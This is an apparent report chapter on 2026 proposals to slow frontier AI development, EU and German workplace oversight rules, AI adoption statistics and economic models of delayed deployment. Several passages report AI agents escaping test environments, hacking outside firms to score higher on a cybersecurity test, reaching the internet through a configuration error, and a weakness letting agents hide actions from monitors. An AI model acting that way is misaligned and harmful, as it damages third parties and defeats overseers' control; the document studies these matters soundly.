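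### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable models. The letter had 1,134 signatories that evening, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and staff of Thinking Machines Lab, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had 1,224, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text and says that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

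The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

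The signatories wanted such tools because companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. A laboratory that stops training falls behind its rivals, and it currently can't easily check whether they have stopped too.

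A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's Sam Altman said afterwards on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". "Harden" is a security term for closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them. Given the incident, he was probably thinking more of defenses against attacks than of employees learning to use an assistant.

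### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the result. He also feared that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

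His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
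- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, though he stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his uses for the time: running the laboratories more carefully, working on alignment (making models act as people intend), studying what happens inside models, and testing more. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time.

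A joint slowdown may also break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) mentions this obstacle in its report on OpenAI's own hopes for coordination. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. But he had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments are slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He therefore wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on a law.

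### Replies from Altman, Zuckerberg and Trump

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He wrote that pacing does not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

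Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also endorsed the call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would slow deployment but not development. It would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

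Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing to Meta's decision to hold back a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, each company can judge when its own products are ready without coordinating with others.

President Trump rejected a slowdown outright. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's third step would require the US and Chinese governments to cooperate. Trump did sign an accord with six technology companies at the end of September, covering internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. If Congress passed a law instead,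 he could veto it.

By contrast, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to pace development together. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### More specific limits in November

The September proposals did not include a way to measure pace. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that no developer would cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models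 have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a set figure.

Developers can measure perplexity during training, before they know what a model can do. But scores are comparable only when everyone tests on the same text divided in the same way, and perplexity does not directly measure hacking or deception. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, gives more detailed ideas. It calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block training as well as releases. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a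 powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

The waiting period would probably slow research by less than its length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research *r* times as fast. With a waiting period of *w* days, the company loses

*w*(1 − 1/*r*)

days of progress per generation. If *r* is 1.2, a 14-day wait costs 2.3 days and a 90-day wait costs 15. These are invented figures, but the loss can never exceed the waiting period itself. It also grows with *r*, so the rule would slow a company most when its models contribute most to research, which is the case Amodei worries about.

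In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait absurdly short. If the dangerous stage is six model generations away once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and even the longer period in the proposed law would add at most about a year and a half. Häggström wants companies to stop, as do Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose bill would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

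### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and lasted two weeks for models that OpenAI was preparing for release. The company's largest planned training run restarted on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

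Another pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses the agents found, and blocked internet access.

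OpenAI decided for itself when its defenses were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

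Anthropic had also suspended some riskier training and outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks in the summer. In November, it began a longer delay by postponing its next model's pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

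Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A waiting period for every model would slow this improvement, whereas a single delay would only postpone it.

Anthropic slowed some deployment as well. It postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its safety standards and limited its own staff's use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. But smaller research projects continued, and on November 9 the company announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An office that uses Claude could easily have missed the slowdown and might have had to adjust to a new model during it.

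Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that embedded evaluation has started at Anthropic, where six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

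### How little the proposals concern people at work

These proposals are based almost entirely on concerns about security and loss of control. The employees' letter includes a wish to "strengthen oversight", but the signatories were worried about how companies and governments would oversee a sudden acceleration in research. Pachocki's milestone concerns researchers' ability to monitor models. Amodei's risk assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security.

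Amodei also lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI and argues that society needs time for public deliberation about how to use it. Altman and Greg Brockman come closer to the language of collaboration in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 30, where they write that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They mean humanity's control over systems that may become far more capable than people, which is a different matter from whether an employee can correct an agent's report. They propose limiting how capable such systems become relative to people.

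A laboratory could meet all of these conditions and still sell an agent that its users can't check. Even if its model were secure against theft, never attacked anyone and honestly tried to help, the manager's quarterly report could still count returned goods as sales. Thinking Machines Lab wants models that let people stay involved in the work. Some of its employees signed the July letter, but this goal is not among the letter's reasons for pacing.

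### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with people who work with AI. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include software for hiring, promoting and dismissing employees and monitoring their performance, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain products. An agent that drafts a sales report or writes ordinary code would usually not count as high-risk, even if its mistakes were expensive.

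Suppose a company uses software to rank 200 job applicants, and a recruiter oversees it. The provider has to design the system so that she can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, for example that it often misjudges foreign diplomas, and interpret its scores correctly;
- notice anomalies, such as a sudden drop in the scores of everyone from one school, and stay aware of her own tendency to rely on the ranking too much, which the law calls automation bias;
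- disregard, override or reverse a result, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

Under Article 26, her employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who understands the software but is not allowed to depart from its ranking would lack the necessary authority.

Article 14 sets no timetable for releasing products. A company can sell its system as soon as it meets the requirements. The Act can still slow some updates, because a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new compliance assessment. But a provider that can repeat the assessment quickly may release new versions as often as it likes, and the recruiter gets no minimum period to learn each one.

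The requirements also describe what the overseer must be able to do, without setting a minimum share of errors she must catch. The law says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which should mean more than adding a button, though how much more is uncertain. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, every tester could have rejected the dangerous one, but few did. A strict regulator might ask providers to run such tests with real users, while a lenient one might accept a manual and a list of known weaknesses.

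In 2026, the EU postponed these duties. They will apply to hiring, employee management and the other listed uses from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

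The delay gives providers more time to build and test oversight features, but they can still sell high-risk systems in the meantime, and employers have longer to introduce them before the oversight rules apply. The effect may last beyond 2027 because, under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

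The later dates also apply to employers' duty to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The duty covers only systems that the workers will be subject to, and it does not give them or their representatives a right to delay the system's use.

### German works councils

Germany already has stronger consultation rules. Employees in a business with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer planning new working methods must inform the council in good time and provide the necessary documents. The two sides must then discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. A 2021 amendment made explicit that these rules cover plans to use AI.

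The council may need help to assess a plan, so the amendment makes it easier to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The law now presumes that an expert is necessary when the council has to assess AI. If the new tool changes people's jobs so much that their skills no longer suffice, the council also has a right to decide on training jointly with the employer, and a conciliation board settles the matter if they can't agree.

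None of this sets a fixed waiting period, and the right to consultation alone doesn't let a council veto a tool. But if a tool can monitor employees' behavior or performance, the employer needs the council's agreement or a decision by the conciliation board before introducing it. This requirement probably covers many workplace agents, since a company account usually records who asked for what and when.

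That power has limits. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court refused a works council's request to make an employer block ChatGPT. The employer had allowed staff to use the service through a web browser and issued guidelines, but employees used their own accounts and paid any costs themselves. The employer couldn't see the data in those accounts, so ChatGPT did not give it a means of monitoring staff that required the council's agreement.

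This result is somewhat perverse if the goal is effective oversight. An employer that provides company accounts, keeps records and could study where people miss errors needs the council's agreement, while one that lets staff use private accounts may not. However, the ruling concerned one company's arrangement for using a chatbot, and doesn't show how German consultation affects the speed or quality of AI adoption in general.

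Employees without such rights can still protest. In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon employees object to the "aggressive rollout" of AI and say that the company is forcing them to use it while investing in a future where it can discard them more easily. They also cite concerns about the climate and authoritarian government. Unlike most of the texts about the pace of frontier AI development, this letter is partly about what employers demand of workers, but signing it doesn't give employees the power to delay a tool.

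### The proposals and rules compared

| Proposal or rule | Target | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Development: tools for slowing automated AI research | None yet | US government, with other countries | None specified | Research may accelerate beyond human understanding and control |
| Amodei, September | Development | Capabilities advance faster than safety work | Companies first, then governments | Embedded evaluators; later agreements | Self-improvement and misbehaving agents |
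| Amodei, November | Development and release | A new frontier model, or unacceptable risk | Regulators | Power to block training or release, if Congress passes a law | Safety must keep up with capability |
| Pachocki's limits | Development | A limit based partly on perplexity | Developers jointly | Voluntary commitment | Researchers can't yet monitor models well enough |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development of superintelligent AI | AI too powerful for people to control | Congress | Permanent ban, if passed | Loss of control |
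| OpenAI's September pause (ended October 1) | Training and internal use | A model reached the internet | OpenAI | The company's own decision | Security |
| Anthropic's delay (until January or later) | Pretraining of the next model | The company raised its safety standards | Anthropic | The company's own decision | Security and alignment |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Deployment of high-risk systems | Sale or use after the new dates | EU lawmakers; national authorities supervise | Fines and removal from the market | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
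| German Works Constitution Act | Deployment at work | An employer plans to use AI | Employer, jointly with the works council on monitoring and some training | Conciliation board and labor courts | Employees' interests when work changes |

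## Whether deployment should wait for people to adapt

The proposals of 2026 mostly concern models that might escape or attack someone, but an older argument for slowing down is about adaptation. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo argued that an economy can adapt to new technology only up to a maximum rate, because prices, contracts and hiring take years to adjust. Nardo wrote that faster progress generally brings further risks but no further benefit, and that AI progress had already exceeded the maximum rate.

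Nardo estimated that society would need five to ten years to adapt to the model behind the first ChatGPT, judging by how long people spend at university or in one job. GPT-4 became available about three months after that model. Nardo wanted to limit growth in the computing power behind the largest models to 58% a year, which would have delayed GPT-4 until 2029.

The figure of five to ten years was a rough intuition. One reader replied that the effects of both models would unfold over the same years, so people wouldn't need separate time to adjust to each, and companies could skip the older model altogether. Nardo's limit also applies to the pace of development, so it wouldn't slow the deployment of existing models.

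For people who work with AI, the argument can be restated in five premises about the pace of deployment:

1. People and organizations can learn to work well with new AI only at a limited rate.
2. Companies now introduce new AI faster than that.
3. Going too fast costs more than it gains.
4. Better interfaces and more reliable models won't close the gap in time.
5. Slowing deployment is feasible, and people would use the time to adapt.

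If all five are true, companies should deploy AI more slowly. But most of them could be true of one workplace and false of another, so the argument may justify waiting only in some workplaces.

### Learning by using the tools

The electrification of factories is good evidence that organizations learn slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on Paul A. David's work to describe this history. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Companies had to experiment to find out which changes worked.

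Individuals also need time to adapt, especially for tasks they do rarely. The manager prepares four reports a year, so she has only four chances a year to see where her agent goes wrong on them.

However, people needed electric motors before they could learn to run an electric factory. OpenAI makes a similar case for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of models so that society can adjust in steps and the company can learn how people use and misuse each one. If it held its models back for several years, people would face a much larger change all at once. Amodei also thinks the whole world should try AI "in as many new ways as possible" so that society discovers new kinds of jobs. The argument could be right even though OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, earn money from the releases they recommend.

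Using a tool teaches people much less if they never find out which of its answers were wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who had more experience with agents were no better at finding silent defects. Iterative deployment also doesn't imply any particular interval, since a company can deploy iteratively by releasing a model every two months or every two years. OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to keep new models from everyone, but it doesn't refute the premise that learning takes time.

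### How far AI has spread at work

AI companies release models quickly, as Anthropic did with Opus in 2026, and some employers admit that they are moving too fast for their staff. TechRadar's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* reports a survey in which 81% of business decision-makers said they invest in new technology faster than they help workers adopt it. Although 91% of decision-makers believed their AI investments were delivering the expected value, 53% of workers said AI tools created friction or extra work. The survey came from Ricoh, which sells workplace technology and services, so these figures may be less reliable than official statistics.

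Narayanan and Kapoor object that adoption takes longer than release. A company can make a product available to everyone overnight, but people still have to change their habits and learn to avoid its risks. They cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Organizations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If people take up new tools only as fast as they can handle them, a rapid series of releases does them little harm.

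More recent figures are available, but they vary widely. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the US Census Bureau's surveys of employers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in four countries. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) covers an OECD survey. Inc. Russia reports data from Ramp, a business payments company. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey.

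| Source | Who took part | Main result | Who collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | 17.3% had used AI in the previous two weeks in mid-November 2025, and 24.6% in early October 2026 | US Census Bureau |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% of firms use AI; executives' own use averages 1.5 hours a week | Academic and central bank economists |
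| Nairametrics | Nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries | 60–75% in most OECD and G20 countries use generative AI at least occasionally; fewer than 10% use it for work daily | OECD, with the polling company Ipsos and Google, which sells AI |
| Inc. Russia | More than 85,000 US companies whose payments Ramp tracks | 56.8% paid for AI in October 2026; median spending was $16.32 per employee a month | Ramp, a vendor, from its own customers' payments |
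| The Tribune | 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs program for small businesses | 86% use AI; 18% of those users have fully integrated it into their core operations | Goldman Sachs, the program's sponsor |

Much of the variation in estimates of AI use depends on who is in the sample. In the Census Bureau's headline figure, a firm with three employees counts as much as one with 3,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of the workforce. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculated that recent rates of use averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with one to four. Employees may also use AI when their employer has no plan for it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that about 41% of individuals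 reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, when the Census figure for firms was about 18%.

The official figures also have problems. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted last winter responded, according to Bonney and colleagues, and businesses that use AI may have been more or less willing to answer than others. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier results aren't comparable. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though the new wording may not be the cause.

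Even so, most of the surveys show that use is still shallow. Bonney and colleagues report that 57% of the firms using AI had it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Firms also seem to adopt AI about when they expect to. TechInformed describes a government working paper in which just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were doing so by the second quarter of 2026. Most employers therefore don't seem to have lost control of the pace.

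But averages are a poor guide to the heaviest users. Among the 1% of Ramp's customers that spend most on AI, the median is about $10,200 per employee a month, more than 600 times the median for all customers. The software company that asked its developers to double their output was under far more pressure than an average firm. Adoption figures also don't show whether people can check the AI's output. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it. The critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI spreads slowly but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using this to understate AI's impact.

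Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most workplaces today. The premise is more plausible for software teams and other heavy users. More workplaces may soon be like them, since the Census figure rose by about 40% in eleven months.

### The cost of haste and the cost of delay

Deploying AI quickly can lead to long review queues, unnoticed errors, and repeated relearning after updates. It may also bring little benefit. Peck describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill without a clear explanation of what the money had achieved. Nairametrics reports an OECD estimate that AI adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but firms may need time to realize these gains because they first have to reorganize their work. An employer that hasn't yet reorganized may lose little by skipping a release.

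Delay can also do harm, and in medicine it can lead to deaths. Grace (2022) mentions in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people a year died of it worldwide. We can't know how many of them a vaccine would have saved. Amodei worries that regulators will similarly hold up AI's medical benefits. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some slow experiments.

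Amodei wants some uses of AI to move faster, but not all. He would let governments block a model that poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. He would also slow job losses, for instance with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. These positions are consistent because they concern different uses of the technology.

Whether rushing deployment does more harm than good depends on the task, how likely harm is, and whether anyone can repair it. For example, delaying an agent for quarterly reports by six months is unlikely to harm patients, and introducing it hastily may do more damage than the delay.

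### When waiting is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the harm can be repaired. Suppose a company could avoid a possible irreversible loss by waiting a year. If *c* is the cost of waiting, *p* the probability of the loss and *L* its size, waiting is worthwhile on average when

*pL* > *c*.

The numbers in this table are invented and could stand for thousands of dollars. Waiting costs 10 in each case.

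| Situation | Average loss avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk of losing 150, which waiting would avert | 15 | Wait |
| 10% risk of losing 30, which waiting would avert | 3 | Go ahead |
| 10% risk of losing 150, but waiting averts it only half the time | 7.5 | Go ahead |
| 10% risk of causing a loss of 150, of which the company bears a third | 5 for the company, 15 for everyone | The company goes ahead, although waiting would be better overall |

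If the company could undo the damage for 20, it would lose only 20 and should go ahead even if the original damage looked much worse. A very risk-averse company might still wait in some of these cases.

People learn more about the danger as time passes, but the calculation treats waiting as a single decision made with fixed information. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this learning for a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, a discovery the economists call a disaster. Some of the sectors that have switched by then will be unable to switch back.

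For their numerical example, the condition for adopting the new technology in a sector simplifies to

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, *O* | The sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology | Equal at the start |
| *μ* | Probability that a disaster will ever happen | 20% at the start |
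| *λ* | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 5% |
| *η* | Probability that the sector can't switch back | 50% |
| *δ* | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| *ρ* | Rate at which future output loses value compared with present output | 4% |
| *g*ₒ, *g*ₙ | Yearly growth of the old and the new technology | 2%; 2.6% or 3.8% |

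The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the yearly risk of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by everything it would then lose. At the start, that risk is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. In the least harmful sector, where *δ* is 1, the damage would cancel the new technology's output, so the sector would lose all the old technology's future output. That is worth 1 / (0.04 − 0.02), or 50 times this year's output. Half a percent of 50 is 0.25, so the sector should switch only if the new technology produces at least 25% more than the old one.

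As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. After 20 years, *μ* falls to about 8%, and the least harmful sector needs an advantage of only about 11%. Sectors where a disaster would do more damage should wait longer. In the example, all sectors have switched after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year.

If the technology grows at 3.8%, complete adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly because it also does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. This result applies when the damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

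The 40 years are not a sensible timetable for office software. They come from a case in which both technologies start out equally productive, so switching gains nothing at first, and the damages are very large. The disasters include mass unemployment and cyberattacks, which are far worse than a miscounted quarterly report. Loss of skill may be the closest equivalent at work. If new employees never learn to prepare a report themselves, their employer can't easily go back to the old way. Acemoglu and Lensman give a similar example from schools, which may be unable to stop students from using chatbots even if it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

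Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. They call this a simplification and acknowledge that early adoption may teach people how to use a technology safely, which is close to OpenAI's argument. If it does, keeping the technology out of every sector would also delay the knowledge people are waiting for, so it would be better to try it first where mistakes would do little harm.

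Another of their results applies more easily to workplaces. Companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage, as in the last row of the table about waiting. They may also adopt in the wrong order, starting with uses that are profitable for them but harmful to others. A tax designed for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need detailed information. The economists also propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which the sectors with the greatest potential for harm have to wait until a set date while the others choose when to adopt.

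### Whether better tools will make waiting unnecessary

Supporters of a slowdown can point to the limits of better interfaces. In the experiment with Magentic-UI, a carefully designed checklist didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Reliability can also take a long time to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI can do and what it does dependably. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed.

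But people don't have to become better supervisors if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 reports wrong and readers catch six of the errors, so four bad reports get through. A newer agent gets only one in 100 wrong, but readers now trust it and catch only one error in five. The newer agent is safer even though oversight is much worse, because on average only 0.8 bad reports in 100 get through.

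This benefit can disappear if people use the more reliable agent for much more work. At ten times the volume, readers would receive 1,000 reports with ten errors and miss eight of them, twice as many as before. A newer agent may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

Software can also do some of the checking. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, auto mode blocked most of the dangerous ones, while most human testers approved them. Training seems unlikely to bring people up to that level. But people may still have to tell even a better model whether the board wants returned goods listed separately.

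This premise is probably the weakest of the five when applied to AI in general, because I don't expect one answer to fit all work. For recognizably dangerous actions, better tools already seem to be closing the gap faster than people could. Human adaptation matters more where only the user knows which result is right, or where nobody will notice an error for months.

### Whether companies can wait, and what they would do meanwhile

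Grace's essay argues that slowing a valuable technology is possible and not unusual. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organized a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939.

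These cases show that restraint is possible, although Grace says some of the caution was probably excessive. She was writing about AI that might kill everyone, and that danger could persuade governments to accept restrictions they would not impose on office software.

A laboratory that stops training while its rivals continue has a serious problem. For an employer that postpones a new tool, the risk depends on how much the tool helps. A software company might fall behind quickly if AI raises its competitors' output by almost half, as He and colleagues estimated for the company they studied. Most employers probably risk less, since few executives have seen any effect on productivity.

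Executives may still feel that they can't wait. Peck quotes a recruiter who says some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership teams because those executives "can't make the jump into AI". But liability already seems to be slowing some risky uses, without any agreement among competitors. A consultant told Peck that banks worry about having to pay when an agent buys something a customer didn't want, and that companies that might be liable are "just stopping the activity". These are impressions from people who sell services to such companies, but Anthropic's stock market filing also lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth.

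Even if companies wait, people may not use the time to adapt. During a six-month delay, the manager would do two more reports with her old agent and get no experience with the new one. She would learn more in a week by running the new agent on the last eight quarters' files, because she already knows the correct totals. For rare tasks, practice with known answers is much more useful than waiting.

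An employer could therefore make the delay depend on a test instead of a date. A department might get the new agent as soon as its staff find eight of ten errors planted in old reports. Departments that practice would get it sooner. A manager in a hurry could plant errors that are too easy to find, so someone outside the department should choose them.

### A general slowdown or a slower rollout

A general slowdown would delay new models or tools for everyone. The rule would be simple, would apply to all competitors, and wouldn't require regulators to understand each workplace. But it would delay a hospital's useful application as well as a careless company's agent. Collaboration would justify a general slowdown only if the premises were true of most users, and the adoption figures don't support that. People who fear that advanced AI will escape human control have other reasons for a general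 slowdown, which don't depend on how many offices use AI.

Dividing work by task is one way to slow the rollout only for the uses that need it. The manager's agent could draft reports now, but she would calculate bonuses herself until it had produced correct figures for a year. But tasks overlap. If she copies a wrong sales total from the draft into the bonus calculation, the agent's mistake affects a task it wasn't supposed to do.

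Employers could also deploy AI at different speeds in different workplaces. A team of experienced accountants who pass the test with planted errors might start at once, while a new team practices for another month. This fits the evidence that people's ability to find errors depends on what they know. But small firms may have no one to prepare such tests, and they already lag in adopting AI. According to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026), 52% of firms with at least 250 employees in OECD countries used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms with ten or more.

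The calculation about waiting is the best argument for dividing work by how easily people can undo it. The manager could let her agent edit copies of her spreadsheets immediately, because she would still have the originals. It would need her approval to delete files, pay invoices or email the board. She would gain experience with the agent while its mistakes are easy to reverse, which answers the objection that people learn only through use. She would still have to review those few actions carefully, and an agent that asks too often may train her to approve requests without checking them.

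An undo button also can't replace skills that people never learned. If the agent prepares every report for three years, the new analysts in her department may not know how to do the job without it, even if it edits only copies and the files are safe. She could have each of them prepare one report a year by hand. That would take a few days per analyst and let the department stop using the agent if it needed to.
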